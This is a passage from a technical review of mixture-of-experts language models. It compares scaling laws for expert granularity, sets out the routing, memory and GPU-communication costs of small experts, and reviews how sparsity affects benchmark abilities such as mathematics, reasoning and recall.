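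In these models, the reference feed-forward layer is 2.5 times as wide as the model instead of four, so G is 1.6 × s. The table gives the size of the term for a model with the dataset's median total parameter count (5.34 billion) and median sparsity (0.944).

| Split factor | G | Part of the loss that depends on expert size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.078 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 0.041 |
| 4 | 6.4 | 0.021 |
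| 8 | 12.8 | 0.011 |

Among runs with equal total parameters, sparsity and training tokens, measured loss fell as s increased to 4. At s = 8, it was flat or slightly higher, but any increase was within the noise between runs. The law predicts a further drop of only 0.010 at that step, and its error on held-out models is 0.008. A drop that small is hard to detect, so the measurements neither confirm it nor establish a rise.

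The narrow confidence interval is little help in deciding whether there is a best expert size. It measures how precisely the runs determine the exponent if the loss follows a power of s, and most of that precision probably comes from the large drop in loss between s = 1 and s = 4. A formula that allowed the loss to rise at larger s might fit the same runs about as well. Sarkar and colleagues do not claim a universal law for expert size and leave values above s = 8 to future work.

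### Why the laws disagree

Converting all four studies to the same definition removes part of the conflict.

| Study | Effect of granularity on the loss | G tested | Best G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | Always falls, toward a limit | 1–16 in the fitted runs | 8–64, rising with compute because of routing |
| Tian and colleagues | Falls, then rises | 4–32 | 16–24 at every budget |
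| Zhao and colleagues | Falls, then rises | About 1–24 | About 7–8 |
| Sarkar and colleagues | Always falls in the law, levels off in the runs | 1.6–12.8 | None in the law |

Krajewski and colleagues fitted their law only to runs with G up to 16, about where Ling's best range begins. Both sets of experiments cover G from 4 to 16, and both show that smaller experts help in that range. They conflict above 16, where Ling has measurements and the 2024 law is an extrapolation. The conflict is small just above 16. The 2024 law recommends G = 32 for a model with 7 billion active parameters, which by Ling's law would increase compute by only 1%.

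Amazon's finest experts are still coarser than Ling's optimum, so a law that only falls as experts get finer is compatible with Ling's results over the range Amazon tested. However, the levelling-off comes a little earlier than Ling's law predicts, since leverage should still rise from 6.1 to 7.0 between G = 6.4 and G = 12.8.

Tian and colleagues give three reasons for their disagreement with the 2024 law. The first, the difference in definition, is sound. The second is that they chose the learning rate and batch size for each compute budget, while Krajewski and colleagues used the same settings throughout. This matters for comparisons between MoE and dense models, but it explains the shape of the curve poorly, because a uniform learning rate, if anything, put the finest experts at a disadvantage in the 2024 study.

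Ling's third reason is that the 2024 study activated 1 of every 64 experts, while Ling's baseline activated 1 of every 32 routed experts. A sparser layer has higher leverage over a dense model, so this difference can help explain why the earlier study reported larger savings. But under Ling's own law, the best granularity is the same at every activation ratio, so the difference cannot explain why the two studies found different optima.

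Three other differences could have shifted Ling's optimum toward coarser experts:

- **Learning rate.** Tian and colleagues derived their rule for learning rates from layers with G = 4. They confirmed it at other activation ratios but report no such check for other expert sizes. All six granularities at a given model size had the same learning rate, although the finest layers had eight times as many experts as the coarsest.
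- **Router weights.** Their router applies the softmax to all experts before it keeps the top k, the order that shrank or reversed the gain from small experts in the NVIDIA experiments of 2025.
- **Balance.** Ling relied on a penalty to keep the load even, whereas the experts in the 2024 study picked their own tokens.

None of these explains the difference between Ling and Tencent. Zhao and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ for models of every size. For their 2.4-billion-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens, Ling's rule gives about three times that rate. If finer layers need lower rates, this low rate should have favored small experts, but Tencent's optimum is coarser than Ling's.

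Training length might explain part of the difference. In the NVIDIA experiments, splitting experts became more useful as training continued, and a low learning rate could have an effect similar to shorter training by slowing the router's training. But Zhao and colleagues found that the effect of expert number did not depend on the amount of data, at least between 10 and 50 billion tokens. The two groups also used different text and learning rate schedules. A direct test would train the same finely split models with both recipes.

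### Better routing and smaller experts

If poor routing causes the rise in loss, the best expert size depends partly on the router, and improving the router could make smaller experts worthwhile. Tian and colleagues tested the reverse by weakening the load-balancing penalty from 0.01 to 0.001, so that some experts received far more tokens than others. The best G dropped from 16–24 to 12–16, and the models performed worse overall.

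They concluded that a router that distributes tokens badly cancels the benefit of having many specialized experts, and that better routing might allow finer ones. The experiment shows that the optimum can move toward coarser experts. It doesn't prove that better routing would move the optimum equally far toward finer ones, because once the load is even, there is little imbalance left to correct.

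The Amazon models provide some evidence on this point, since Sarkar and colleagues went to unusual lengths to keep experts in use. Besides adjusting a bias for each expert, they changed the router in three ways:

1. They rescaled every expert's row in the router to the same length, so that no expert could win tokens merely by having larger weights.
2. They added a little random noise when drawing up a list of candidate experts for each token. The final choice from the list used the scores without noise. Experts that narrowly missed selection thus got an occasional chance to learn, while very unsuitable ones did not.
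3. They rescaled the weights of the chosen experts to add up to one, which avoids the problem that NVIDIA found with small experts.

They counted an expert as starved if it received less than 5% of an even share of the tokens in a batch. In their four largest runs, the number of starved experts fell to almost zero early in training and stayed there, but the measured losses still stopped improving at G = 12.8. Good balance and a suitable weighting did not produce a visible gain at that point, although the expected gain was small and the comparison was noisy.

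Even load is also a limited measure of good routing. A router could give every expert the same number of tokens and still send many tokens to experts poorly suited to them. The more experts there are, the finer the distinctions the router has to learn.

### Predictions for much smaller experts

The choice of formula matters most for designs with very small experts. For example, raising G from 24 to 128 in a model of width 2,048 shrinks each expert from about 341 neurons to 64. No study in the table above trained such a model.

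For a model with 1 billion active and 43 billion total parameters, the 2024 law predicts that the loss would fall by another 0.012. The Amazon law predicts a drop of about 0.005 for its median model. By Ling's law, the finer model would need 37% more compute to reach the same loss. The Tencent law predicts the worst result, a rise of about 0.2 for the 2.4-billion-parameter model. Its formula, like Ling's, gives the same penalty to equal ratios above and below the optimum, so it predicts the same loss for 46 active experts as for one.

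Extrapolated further, Ling's parabola predicts that the whole advantage over a dense model disappears at a G of about 1,700, which corresponds to experts with five neurons each in a model of width 2,048. The fitted data provide hardly any support for this figure, and no more for the 2024 law's prediction that such experts would be slightly better than larger ones. Deciding between the two predictions would require training models with tiny experts.

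### Expert sizes in open models

Zhao and colleagues list the active experts and parameter counts of nine open models from 2025 and note that most activate 8 or 9 experts, close to the optimum of 6.78 they found. The table adds the widths in the models' released configurations, from which G is calculated, and Ling's pilot model. The last column compares each model's granularity with the best granularity under Ling's law at that model's activation ratio.

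| Model | Model width | Expert width | G | Routed experts | Active (routed + shared) | Extra compute under Ling's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 2,880 | 2,880 | 4 | 128 | 4 + 0 | 38% |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 2,880 | 2,880 | 4 | 32 | 4 + 0 | 23% |
| Hunyuan-A13B (Tencent) | 4,096 | 3,072 | 5.3 | 64 | 8 + 1 | 15% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (Alibaba) | 2,048 | 768 | 10.7 | 128 | 8 + 0 | 5% |
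| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | 4,096 | 1,536 | 10.7 | 128 | 8 + 0 | 5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (Zhipu AI) | 4,096 | 1,408 | 11.6 | 128 | 8 + 1 | 4% |
| GLM-4.5 (Zhipu AI) | 5,120 | 1,536 | 13.3 | 160 | 8 + 1 | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 7,168 | 2,048 | 14 | 256 | 8 + 1 | 2% |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 7,168 | 2,048 | 14 | 384 | 8 + 1 | 3% |
| Ling-mini-beta (Ant Group) | 2,048 | 384 | 21.3 | 384 | 12 + 1 | under 1% |

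(The widths agree with the models' published sizes. Kimi K2, for example, has 60 MoE layers. With 384 gated experts per layer and 3 × 7,168 × 2,048 weights per expert, they hold about 1.01 trillion weights.)

The models that activate eight routed experts have granularities from 5.3 to 14, so they use the same number of active experts but differ in expert size. Their shared choice of eight is weak evidence that eight is optimal, because developers may have copied a setting that worked for others.

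OpenAI's two models are the clearest exceptions to both laws, but the predicted harm depends on the law. gpt-oss-20b has 4 active experts, which is outside the range that Zhao and colleagues recommend, yet their formula predicts that this increases loss by only about 0.003. Under Ling's law, making experts as wide as the model wastes considerable training compute.

Apart from Ling-mini-beta, every model in the table has coarser experts than Ling recommends. For those with a G between 10 and 14, Ling's law predicts that moving to the optimum would save only 2% to 5% of training compute, a saving that less efficient hardware use could easily cancel. None of the ten models is nearly as fine-grained as designs that use very small experts for interpretability.

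## What small experts cost in routing and hardware

The laws above mostly measure compute in floating-point operations, which understate the running time of models with small experts. These models score more experts, move more data within and between GPUs, and replace large matrix multiplications with small ones that use the hardware poorly.

### The router's share of the computation

Krajewski and colleagues included the router in the compute formula of their 2024 study. For each training token, one transformer block takes

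12 × (model width)² × c_f + model width × E × G × c_r

operations. The first term covers the attention weights and the active expert weights, and the second covers the router, which has one row of weights for each of the E × G experts. The constants c_f and c_r are the number of operations per weight. If they are equal, then

router cost / cost of the rest of the block = E × G / (12 × model width)

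Since G is 4 × model width / expert width, the model width cancels and the ratio becomes E / (3 × expert width). So at a given expansion rate, the router's relative compute depends only on how many neurons each expert has.

The table gives three cases with E = 64. Its last column uses the 2024 study's constants of 14 operations per router weight and 6 per non-router weight.

| Model width | G | Neurons per expert | Experts | Router cost relative to the rest, equal constants | With 14 and 6 operations |
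|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 16 | 512 | 1,024 | 4% | 10% |
| 256 | 64 | 16 | 4,096 | 133% | 311% |
| 2,048 | 8,192 | 1 | 524,288 | 21 times | 50 times |

The middle row shows the model whose loss got worse at G = 64. Of the 14 operations, 6 compute the scores and their gradients, as for any other weight. The other 8 carry tokens to the experts and results back, in both the forward and backward passes. Krajewski and colleagues note that the total varies from 6 to 20 depending on the implementation.

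Routing adds a modest amount of compute at ordinary expert sizes. The router adds about 11% to training compute in the recommended model with 1 billion active parameters, and between 4% and 13% in the other recommended models. It adds proportionally less in Kimi K2, where the router has about 2.8 million weights per layer, compared with 396 million in the nine experts that process a token.

With single-neuron experts, the ratio stays at E/3 however wide the model is. Such a layer is practical only if it can find suitable experts without scoring them all. PEER, which uses single-neuron experts, does this with product-key retrieval.

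### A comparison by wall-clock time

For a given training time, G = 8 beat G = 16 in a small model with 7 million active parameters and a width of 384. Krajewski and colleagues trained the model on 66 billion tokens, using NVIDIA A100 GPUs. At G = 16, each expert had only 96 neurons.

Based on operation counts alone, the 2024 law predicts about the same loss for G = 8 and G = 16. Going from 8 to 16 lowers this model's predicted loss by about 0.022 on the same text. But it also raises the computation per token by about a fifth, so with equal compute the finer model trains on 17% fewer tokens, which raises the predicted loss by about the same amount. The measured advantage of G = 8 suggests that routing took more time than its operation count implies, although the law's error of 0.015 is too large to settle such a close comparison.

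Fine-grained models still reached a given loss considerably sooner than models with full-sized experts. However, the run is weak evidence about much larger models, because its model had only about 300 million parameters in total, few enough to fit on one GPU. A large MoE model has to spread its experts over many GPUs and send tokens between them.

### Memory traffic and small multiplications

A GPU has to fetch weights and token vectors from memory before it can multiply them. If a program does few operations for each byte it moves, the arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting. Guo, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *SonicMoE*, derived this ratio for the forward pass of a gated expert that stores each number in two bytes:

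operations per byte = 3 / (2/model width + 2/expert width + 3/tokens per expert)

The ratio of computation to data movement falls as experts get narrower, and it cannot exceed 1.5 times the expert width. Each expert reads and writes a full vector for every token it receives, even if it has only a few neurons.

For example, in a model of width 2,048 where each expert receives 4,096 tokens at a time, an expert with 512 neurons does about 530 operations per byte, one with 64 neurons about 90, and one with a single neuron 1.5. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs can do roughly 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at this precision and read about 8 terabytes per second, so they need around 280 operations per byte to reach peak speed. Experts with 512 neurons exceed that. With 64-neuron experts, the GPU could reach at most a third of its peak speed, and with single-neuron experts about half a percent.

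Adding experts without activating more of them also lowers the ratio, because each expert then receives fewer tokens. It wastes computation on padding too. GPUs multiply matrices in blocks called tiles, often of 128 rows, and fill incomplete tiles with empty rows. If a GPU processes 16,384 tokens and sends each to 8 of 384 experts, an expert receives 341 tokens on average. These take up three tiles, or 384 rows, of which 11% are empty. With four times as many experts and still 8 active, an expert receives 85 tokens on average, and a third of its only tile is empty. Splitting experts and activating proportionally more of them avoids this problem, because the number of tokens per expert stays the same.

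But splitting experts into smaller ones increases the memory needed for training. A training program must keep intermediate results until it computes the gradients. Common MoE programs such as ScatterMoE keep a copy of each token's vector for every expert that processes it, so doubling the number of active experts doubles this part of the memory.

Very small multiplications can also leave the GPU idle, because they finish faster than the CPU can launch new ones. Sarkar and colleagues found this in small models, where many multiplications took less than 0.1 milliseconds and a single portion of a training batch required tens of thousands of GPU programs, or kernels. The number of launches grows with the number of experts stored on each GPU.

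### Sending tokens between GPUs

When a layer's experts are spread over many GPUs, each token's vector must travel to the GPUs that hold its experts, and the results must travel back. *LatentMoE* (Elango, Bhatia and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) reports that the data sent per token is proportional to the number of active experts times the model width, regardless of the experts' width. Halving the width of every expert and activating twice as many therefore doubles the traffic but leaves the experts' computation unchanged.

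Their example is Qwen3-235B, with experts 1,536 neurons wide, running on 64 GPUs joined by fast links. They estimate that communication takes about nine times as long as the experts' computation when the GPUs process large batches. This looks too high, because their formula counts one matrix multiplication per expert, but this model's gated experts need three. Correcting for this gives a ratio of about three. The estimate also assumes that the GPUs and links run at their theoretical peak. Even so, communication takes longer than computation here, and halving the expert width doubles the ratio.

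A model that has to answer quickly works on small batches, and the main cost is then loading expert weights from memory. Elango and colleagues calculate that an expert in this example needs at least 1,418 tokens per batch before computation becomes the bottleneck, while interactive services typically supply a few hundred. (This threshold also falls if one counts all three multiplications.)

Throughput also depends on where the experts are located. Sarkar and colleagues trained on servers with eight GPUs each. Throughput rose as they spread the experts over up to eight GPUs but fell when they used 16, because tokens then had to cross to another server over slower links. The slowest transfers between servers took hundreds or thousands of times as long as a typical one, and a layer can't finish until the last result arrives.

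An uneven load slows the whole layer because the other GPUs must wait for the busiest one. If that GPU receives 30% more tokens than average, the expert computation takes about 30% longer, even though the operation count is the same. The 2024 runs avoided this delay because each expert picked the same number of tokens. Guo and colleagues point out that a model cannot use this method directly when it generates text, because the experts would have to choose from tokens some of which do not exist yet.

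### Operations a cluster can deliver

Sarkar and colleagues at Amazon combined these costs with their loss law in a method called MOSAIC. It starts from the difference between model FLOPs, the operations that training requires in theory, and the operations a particular cluster can deliver in the time available:

deliverable FLOPs = peak FLOPs of the cluster × utilization × share of time spent training

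Utilization is the fraction of the GPUs' peak speed used for operations the model requires, so recomputing earlier results to save memory does not count. The last factor allows for interruptions such as hardware failures and saving the model. Utilization depends on the architecture, so two models given the same cluster for the same number of days have different compute budgets.

To predict utilization, the researchers built a performance model:

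1. They timed the basic operations on the target hardware, including matrix multiplications of many shapes, attention, routing and data transfers of different sizes.
2. For each candidate architecture, the program lists the possible ways to divide the model among the GPUs and discards those that need too much memory.
3. It estimates the duration of a training step for each remaining layout by adding up computation, communication that does not overlap with computation, and time that GPUs spend waiting for one another. For computation in the transformer blocks, it takes either the GPU's working time or the time needed to launch the kernels, whichever is longer.
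4. It applies a correction for effects that isolated timings miss, mainly slow transfers between servers. This is the only part fitted to complete training steps.
5. It picks the fastest layout and calculates how many tokens the cluster can process in the available time. The loss law then predicts the final loss.

The separate timings for small experts were important because treating a layer's many small multiplications as one large one would have overstated utilization by up to a factor of ten. Sarkar and colleagues compared the predictions with measurements for models with 0.7, 5.4 and 18 billion active parameters and found an average error of 9% to 13%.

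Inactive experts add no model FLOPs, so the loss law predicts the lowest loss for the sparsest permitted model at every model-FLOP budget. The predicted loss would eventually rise with sparsity, but only beyond the range of the training data.

Hardware limits can change which sparsity is best. In the researchers' example, a cluster of 32 B200 GPUs is available for five days, and the planned training run requires 3.3 × 10²¹ model FLOPs. The GPUs could perform at most about 3.1 × 10²² operations in that time, so the run is feasible only if utilization reaches 10.6%. Under the loss law alone, the best sparsity is the highest permitted, with 98.5% of parameters inactive, but above 96% the cluster can't complete the required operations in time. When each architecture trains on as many tokens as its speed allows, the best sparsity is between the lowest and highest permitted values, and its predicted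 loss is 0.031 lower than at the highest.

### Expert size under a hardware budget

Model FLOPs don't capture how slowly small experts run. On 512 GPUs with 95.8% of parameters inactive, the architecture with the finest experts had the lowest predicted loss for a given number of model FLOPs, but each operation took 2.66 times as long as with the coarsest experts. Going from the least to the most sparse architecture changed the time per operation by a smaller factor, 1.70.

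Under Amazon's definition, splitting experts doesn't change how many are active, so a finer model does less computation per token but sends the same amount of data. Splitting in DeepSeekMoE sends more data for the same computation. Both methods raise the ratio of data sent to expert computation equally, so DeepSeekMoE's splitting should slow training in a similar way.

Sarkar and colleagues then searched for the best architecture to train on 256 GPUs for 20 days. Their finest experts had G = 12.8 by this report's definition, and architectures with that granularity reached a median utilization of about 8%. At G = 3.2 it was 13% to 20%. The lowest predicted loss came from a model with G = 6.4 and a utilization of 12.4%, even though it completed over a third fewer operations than the architecture with the highest utilization.

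They repeated the search for other training times and for clusters of 128 to 1,024 GPUs. G = 6.4 was best for most budgets, often by a very small margin. The finest experts were best only with the longest training time, and G = 3.2 was best only on the largest cluster.

These results are predictions, and the 20-day search extrapolates the loss law to about 150 times the compute of the largest run used to fit it. As a test, the researchers trained four of the proposed models on 64 GPUs:

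| Model | Routed experts | G | Active parameters | Total parameters | Measured utilization (highest = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 6.4 | 8.5 billion | 250 billion | 0.84 |
| 2 | 128 | 12.8 | 5.6 billion | 126.4 billion | 0.69 |
| 3 | 32 | 6.4 | 8.5 billion | 66.0 billion | 0.91 |
| 4 | 32 | 3.2 | 7.3 billion | 65.8 billion | 1.00 |

The ranking by utilization was exactly as predicted. Models 3 and 4 give the clearest evidence about expert size because they have almost the same total parameters and similar sparsity. Model 3, with the smaller experts, had lower loss at equal model FLOPs and at equal hardware use, so halving the experts' size was worthwhile despite the lower utilization.

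Model 2 did better than model 1 at equal model FLOPs for much of training, but the curves met near 10²² operations. At equal hardware use, model 1 overtook model 2 much earlier because it got about 1.2 times as much useful computation from the same GPUs. Model 1 also has twice as many total parameters, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of expert size.

The preferred G of 6.4 is well below Ling's optimum of 16 to 24, but the researchers do not present 6.4 as a general optimum. They used a fairly basic version of the Megatron training software without several newer optimizations, including DeepEP, a library for sending tokens between GPUs. They acknowledge that better software could change the best expert size.

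Designers of large models may also have some freedom to choose an architecture for its speed. Wan and colleagues trained more than 670 MoE models with compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs and found that the range of architectures with nearly optimal loss widens as compute grows. Their main experiments varied active and total parameters but kept 8 of 288 experts active, so the finding may not extend to much larger numbers of tiny experts.

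### Kernels for fine-grained experts

Better kernels can recover much of the lost speed at ordinary expert sizes. One example is SonicMoE, from researchers at Princeton, Berkeley and Together AI.

Rearranging the gradient calculation saves memory because the program no longer has to keep a copy of each token for every active expert. It keeps only the original token vectors, the experts' hidden values and the routing information. Memory for intermediate results then stays constant as experts get smaller, and equals that of a dense model with the same number of active parameters.

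SonicMoE also fetches and stores data while the arithmetic units are computing, and it combines steps to avoid writing intermediate results to memory and reading them back. Its third change, token rounding, avoids padding. The router adds or drops tokens so that each expert receives a multiple of 128, which changes an expert's set of tokens by at most one tile. It drops the least suitable tokens first.

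| Test | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MoE computation, 7-billion-parameter model, H100 GPUs | ScatterMoE | 1.86 times as fast, 45% less memory for intermediate results |
| Complete training, same model size | ScatterMoE | 213 billion tokens a day on 64 GPUs, against 225 billion on 96 |
| Forward pass, model the size of OLMoE, B300 GPUs | DeepGEMM | 25% faster |
| Gradient computation, same model | DeepGEMM | 15% faster |
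| Token rounding with four times as many experts | Ordinary top-k routing | 16% faster |

Complete training speeds up by 42% per GPU, less than the 86% for the MoE computation alone, because attention and other work take as long as before. In models with under 2 billion parameters, Guo and colleagues found no loss of quality from token rounding. They describe it as reliable when experts receive at least two tiles of tokens on average. With 16,384 tokens on a GPU and tiles of 128, that requires an activation ratio of at least 1.6%, which a layer with very many experts may not meet.

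They also varied the granularity of a 30-billion-parameter model, from 2 active experts out of 32 to 16 out of 256. On average, the forward pass ran at 88% of the speed they considered attainable with NVIDIA's standard matrix library. That is encouraging for models like Qwen3 or OLMoE. For experts with only a few neurons, though, moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic, so even if the two overlap, the layer can't run faster than the data moves.

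### Experts in a compressed dimension

LatentMoE reduces the amount of data sent to experts instead of moving it more efficiently. A matrix shared by all the routed experts in a layer compresses each token's vector before the layer sends it to them. The experts work on the short vector, and a second shared matrix expands their combined output back to the model width. If the vector is a quarter as long, each transfer carries a quarter of the data, and each expert has a quarter of the weights but the same number of hidden neurons.

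Elango and colleagues propose two ways to use the savings. Both give the layer four times as many experts, which restores the original number of expert weights. The first keeps the number of active experts the same, so it needs only a quarter of the original traffic. The second, which they recommend, also activates four times as many experts, which returns traffic to its original level but improves predictions. Under the second option, a layer with 6 of 128 routed experts active would instead have 24 of 512 active.

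The researchers tested the design in models with up to 95 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. They report that it was consistently more accurate than standard MoE models with the same computation and number of parameters. NVIDIA has since adopted it for the Nemotron-3 Super and Ultra models.

Because granularity is defined by hidden width, an expert in a LatentMoE layer can have the same G as a standard expert with only a quarter of the weights. The design therefore allows more and smaller experts without increasing traffic, but the router still scores every expert using the full-length vector, so its computation grows with the number of experts. Compressing the vector too much also loses information the experts need. Compression may also hurt interpretability, because fitting the same features into fewer dimensions could increase the superposition that small experts are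 supposed to reduce.

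## Which abilities gain and which lose

The scaling laws rank models by loss, averaged over all the tokens in a body of text. A model can lower that average by recalling more names and dates or by following an argument better, so two models with the same loss may have different abilities. For example, a design that doesn't raise the loss could still make a model worse at mathematics.

### Ling-mini-beta on 34 tests

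Tian and colleagues also report scores on each test for Ling-mini-beta and their 6.1-billion-parameter dense model. The two models had nearly the same final loss, but the paper is inconsistent about which was lower. They write in the introduction that Ling-mini-beta had the lower loss, but when describing the training they write that it nearly matched the dense model.

| Test | Ling-mini-beta | Dense model |
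|---|---|---|
| Average of all 34 tests | 45.5 | 44.0 |
| General knowledge and reasoning (9 tests) | 56.2 | 55.8 |
| Professional knowledge (6) | 44.7 | 44.0 |
| Reading comprehension (2) | 71.6 | 69.2 |
| Code (8) | 39.8 | 36.9 |
| Mathematics (9) | 34.7 | 32.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 35.7 | 48.0 |
| Multi-LogiEval (logical deduction) | 61.3 | 55.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 29.8 | 23.7 |
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 58.0 | 59.2 |
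| HumanEval-Plus (short programs) | 51.8 | 35.4 |

The MoE model did better on 25 of the 34 tests and in every category. The large exception is BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult, mostly multi-step reasoning tasks, where it scored 12.3 points lower. If efficiency leverage were defined by benchmark score instead of loss, Ling-mini-beta's leverage on this benchmark would be below 7. But it scored higher on Multi-LogiEval and MATH, so it is hard to argue that the model is worse at reasoning in general.

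Ling-mini-beta's largest lead, on HumanEval-Plus, is also doubtful. HumanEval-Plus uses the same problems as an older test, HumanEval, but checks the programs more strictly, so a model should not score higher on it. Ling-mini-beta scored 35.4 on HumanEval and 51.8 on HumanEval-Plus, which suggests that the two tests were run with different prompts or settings. Without HumanEval-Plus, the model's average lead shrinks from 1.5 points to 1.1.

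The comparison cannot show what caused any of these differences, because the two models differ in several ways at once. Ling-mini-beta has half the dense model's width, 20 layers instead of 28 and a seventh of the active parameters. It is also very sparse and has small experts.

### Recall and total parameters

In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) argued that adding experts improves a model's memorization more than its reasoning. They began with a graph puzzle in which the model reads a list of edges and decides whether a two-step path leads from one given vertex to another. They proved that, however many experts it has, a single-layer transformer needs a width of at least order V/log N to solve the puzzle, where V is the number of vertices and N is the length of the input. A dense transformer of width V can solve it.

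The limit arises because attention has to fit the relevant information about the edges into a vector before the experts process it. If the vector is too short, no set of experts can recover what is missing. The proof holds regardless of what comes after attention, so the limit applies equally to narrow dense models. MoE models do worse in the comparison because Jelassi and colleagues match total parameters. An MoE model with K experts can then be only 1/√K as wide as the dense one, or an eighth as wide with 64 experts. Splitting a layer's experts without changing the model width would bring the model no closer to the limit.

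In theory, MoE models can memorize with fewer active parameters than dense models. To learn arbitrary labels for n random sequences, a dense transformer needs about n parameters, all of them active, ignoring logarithmic factors. An MoE model of width m with K experts needs only about n/K + K × m active parameters, because the router can give each expert a different share of the sequences to store. For a million sequences, a width of 100 and 100 experts, the MoE model needs about 20,000 active parameters and the dense model needs about a million, though both need about a million parameters in total.

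Small trained models behaved similarly. In one task, they had to memorize a phone book of invented names and numbers, with up to 3 million entries. The largest phone book a model could learn with 90% accuracy depended on its total parameters, even when few of them were active. In the other task, they had to find shortest paths in graphs with 50 vertices. Adding experts helped little there, and accuracy depended mainly on active parameters.

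Jelassi and colleagues then trained language models on about 65 billion tokens of either general text or mathematics. At equal total parameters, MoE models roughly matched dense ones on factual questions but did worse on common-sense and mathematical tests. This comparison puts MoE models at a disadvantage because they use far fewer weights per token. For example, a dense model of width 2,048 used more than 40 times as many weights per token (excluding embeddings) as the MoE model it was compared with, which had a width of 256 and 256 experts. At equal loss, the MoE models did better than dense ones on factual questions and about as well on both kinds of reasoning test.

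### Reading comprehension at equal loss

In their 2025 study of sparsity, Abnar and colleagues tested their models on benchmarks, with a few worked examples in each prompt. On most tests of language understanding, world knowledge and common sense, a model's error depended on its loss and hardly at all on its sparsity. But on reading comprehension tests such as SQuAD and CoQA, which ask questions about a given passage, denser models did slightly better at the same loss. In their introduction, the researchers describe this exception more broadly as tasks that require reasoning, but their results support it only for reading comprehension.

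Even that claim may not hold for all reading tests. At nearly equal loss, Ling-mini-beta beat the dense model on both parts of RACE, a multiple-choice reading test. Abnar and colleagues suspected that sparser models did worse because they do less computation per token, but said this needed further analysis.

### Lower loss with worse mathematics

Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, found a larger divergence between loss and ability. They trained MoE models with 8 to 256 experts per layer and routed each token to 2 to 16 of them. All the models trained on the same 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of them mathematics.

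Adding experts lowered the training loss throughout, and scores on TriviaQA and HellaSwag rose accordingly. On GSM8K and a harder variant, GSM-Plus, scores rose up to a point and then fell, even though the loss was still improving. A second set of models, trained mostly on Python code, showed the same rise and fall on programming tests.

The number of active parameters and the number of training tokens per total parameter accounted for most of this. At the same loss, models that activated more experts were better at mathematics. Sparser models still did better when few parameters were active, but denser ones did better when many were. Accuracy in mathematics peaked near 20 training tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion total parameters for 125 billion tokens. Recall kept improving as models grew beyond that size.

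Nakamura and colleagues suggest that very sparse layers give each expert too little data. An expert trains on about 31 billion tokens on average when 2 of 8 experts are active, but on only about 1 billion when 2 of 256 are. The extra experts can still store facts, but reasoning seems to need more training per parameter.

This could explain why Jelassi and colleagues saw no deficit in reasoning at equal loss. Judging from its dimensions, the largest of those MoE models had about 4 billion total parameters and therefore at least 15 tokens per parameter. A model from the later study with a width of 1,024 and 256 experts has about 26 billion parameters and fewer than 5 tokens per parameter. The two groups also label tests differently, with Jelassi and colleagues counting HellaSwag as a reasoning test and Nakamura and colleagues counting it as a test of memorization.

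Models with the same architecture and the same loss can still differ in reasoning ability. When Nakamura and colleagues varied the training settings of a model with 16 experts, lower learning rates and smaller initial weights gave better mathematics scores at the same loss, while recall hardly changed. Someone comparing two architectures could therefore mistake the effect of a training setting for the effect of the design.

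Loss and benchmark scores also diverged in *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026). The models' layers include null experts, which do nothing, so the router can give some tokens less computation and others more. At constant average computation, adding null experts always lowered the training loss, but the average score on ten benchmarks rose and then fell. The evidence is only loosely comparable because these models started from trained dense models and most of the tests involved images.

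### More samples, longer answers and further training

Generating more tokens did not fully compensate for sparse models' weakness at mathematics, which may come from doing less computation per token. Nakamura and colleagues had each model answer every GSM8K problem 128 times and took the most common answer. This raised scores, but adding experts beyond a certain point still lowered them. Reinforcement learning with GRPO, which rewards answers that are better than the average of several attempts, also raised scores without removing the decline. Activating more experts only at test time did not help either.

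Some additional results are less clear-cut. In models with 8 active experts, the decline shrank as the number of sampled answers grew, while in models with 2 it became larger. The researchers also repeated the experiment with GSM8K problems and their synthetic variants removed from the pretraining text. The decline still appeared before reinforcement learning, but the pattern afterward was different, and they left explaining this to future work. Whether post-training can close the gap may therefore depend on what the models learned beforehand.

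Abnar and colleagues are more optimistic about longer answers. They tested several dense models and one MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen1.5 series on GSM8K, varying the length of the worked examples to make the models write longer or shorter solutions. Each additional word raised the MoE model's accuracy by more than they would have expected for a dense model with as many active parameters. But the MoE model may have gained more simply because it is more capable, since it has more total parameters than such a dense model, and larger dense models also gained more per word than smaller ones. The experiment also did not compare models with equal loss, so it cannot show that longer answers close a gap between them.

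### Longer training and equal compute

Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that more training text could make sparser models the better choice even for reasoning. They trained one model on a trillion tokens instead of 125 billion, which raised its TriviaQA score from 27.9 to 53.5 but its GSM8K score only from 31.8 to 36.3. They attribute the small gain in mathematics to a shortage of good mathematical text. They did this at only one level of sparsity, with 2 of 16 experts active, so they did not test whether the best sparsity changed.

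A later paper, *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026), found no such decline. With training compute matched, greater sparsity consistently improved both the average over 14 benchmarks and the reasoning score (BIG-Bench Hard and GSM8K) at 0.3, 0.6 and 1 billion active parameters. The amount of training text may explain the different result. One of the paper's comparisons uses about 1.5 × 10²² FLOPs per model. For a model with 0.6 billion active and 2.9 billion total parameters, that is roughly 4 trillion tokens, or about 1,400 per total parameter.

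The same study also tested looping, which passes tokens through a set of layers repeatedly and so adds computation but no parameters. It estimates that looping roughly halves the total parameters needed for a given reasoning score, which is further evidence that reasoning depends on computation per token.

When dense and MoE models have the same compute budget, the dense model's advantage on reasoning tests can disappear. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) reports that an MoE model with 27 billion total parameters outperformed a 4-billion-parameter dense model on every benchmark, including BIG-Bench Hard, GSM8K and MATH. The dense model that beat Ling-mini-beta on BIG-Bench Hard had used seven times as much training compute.

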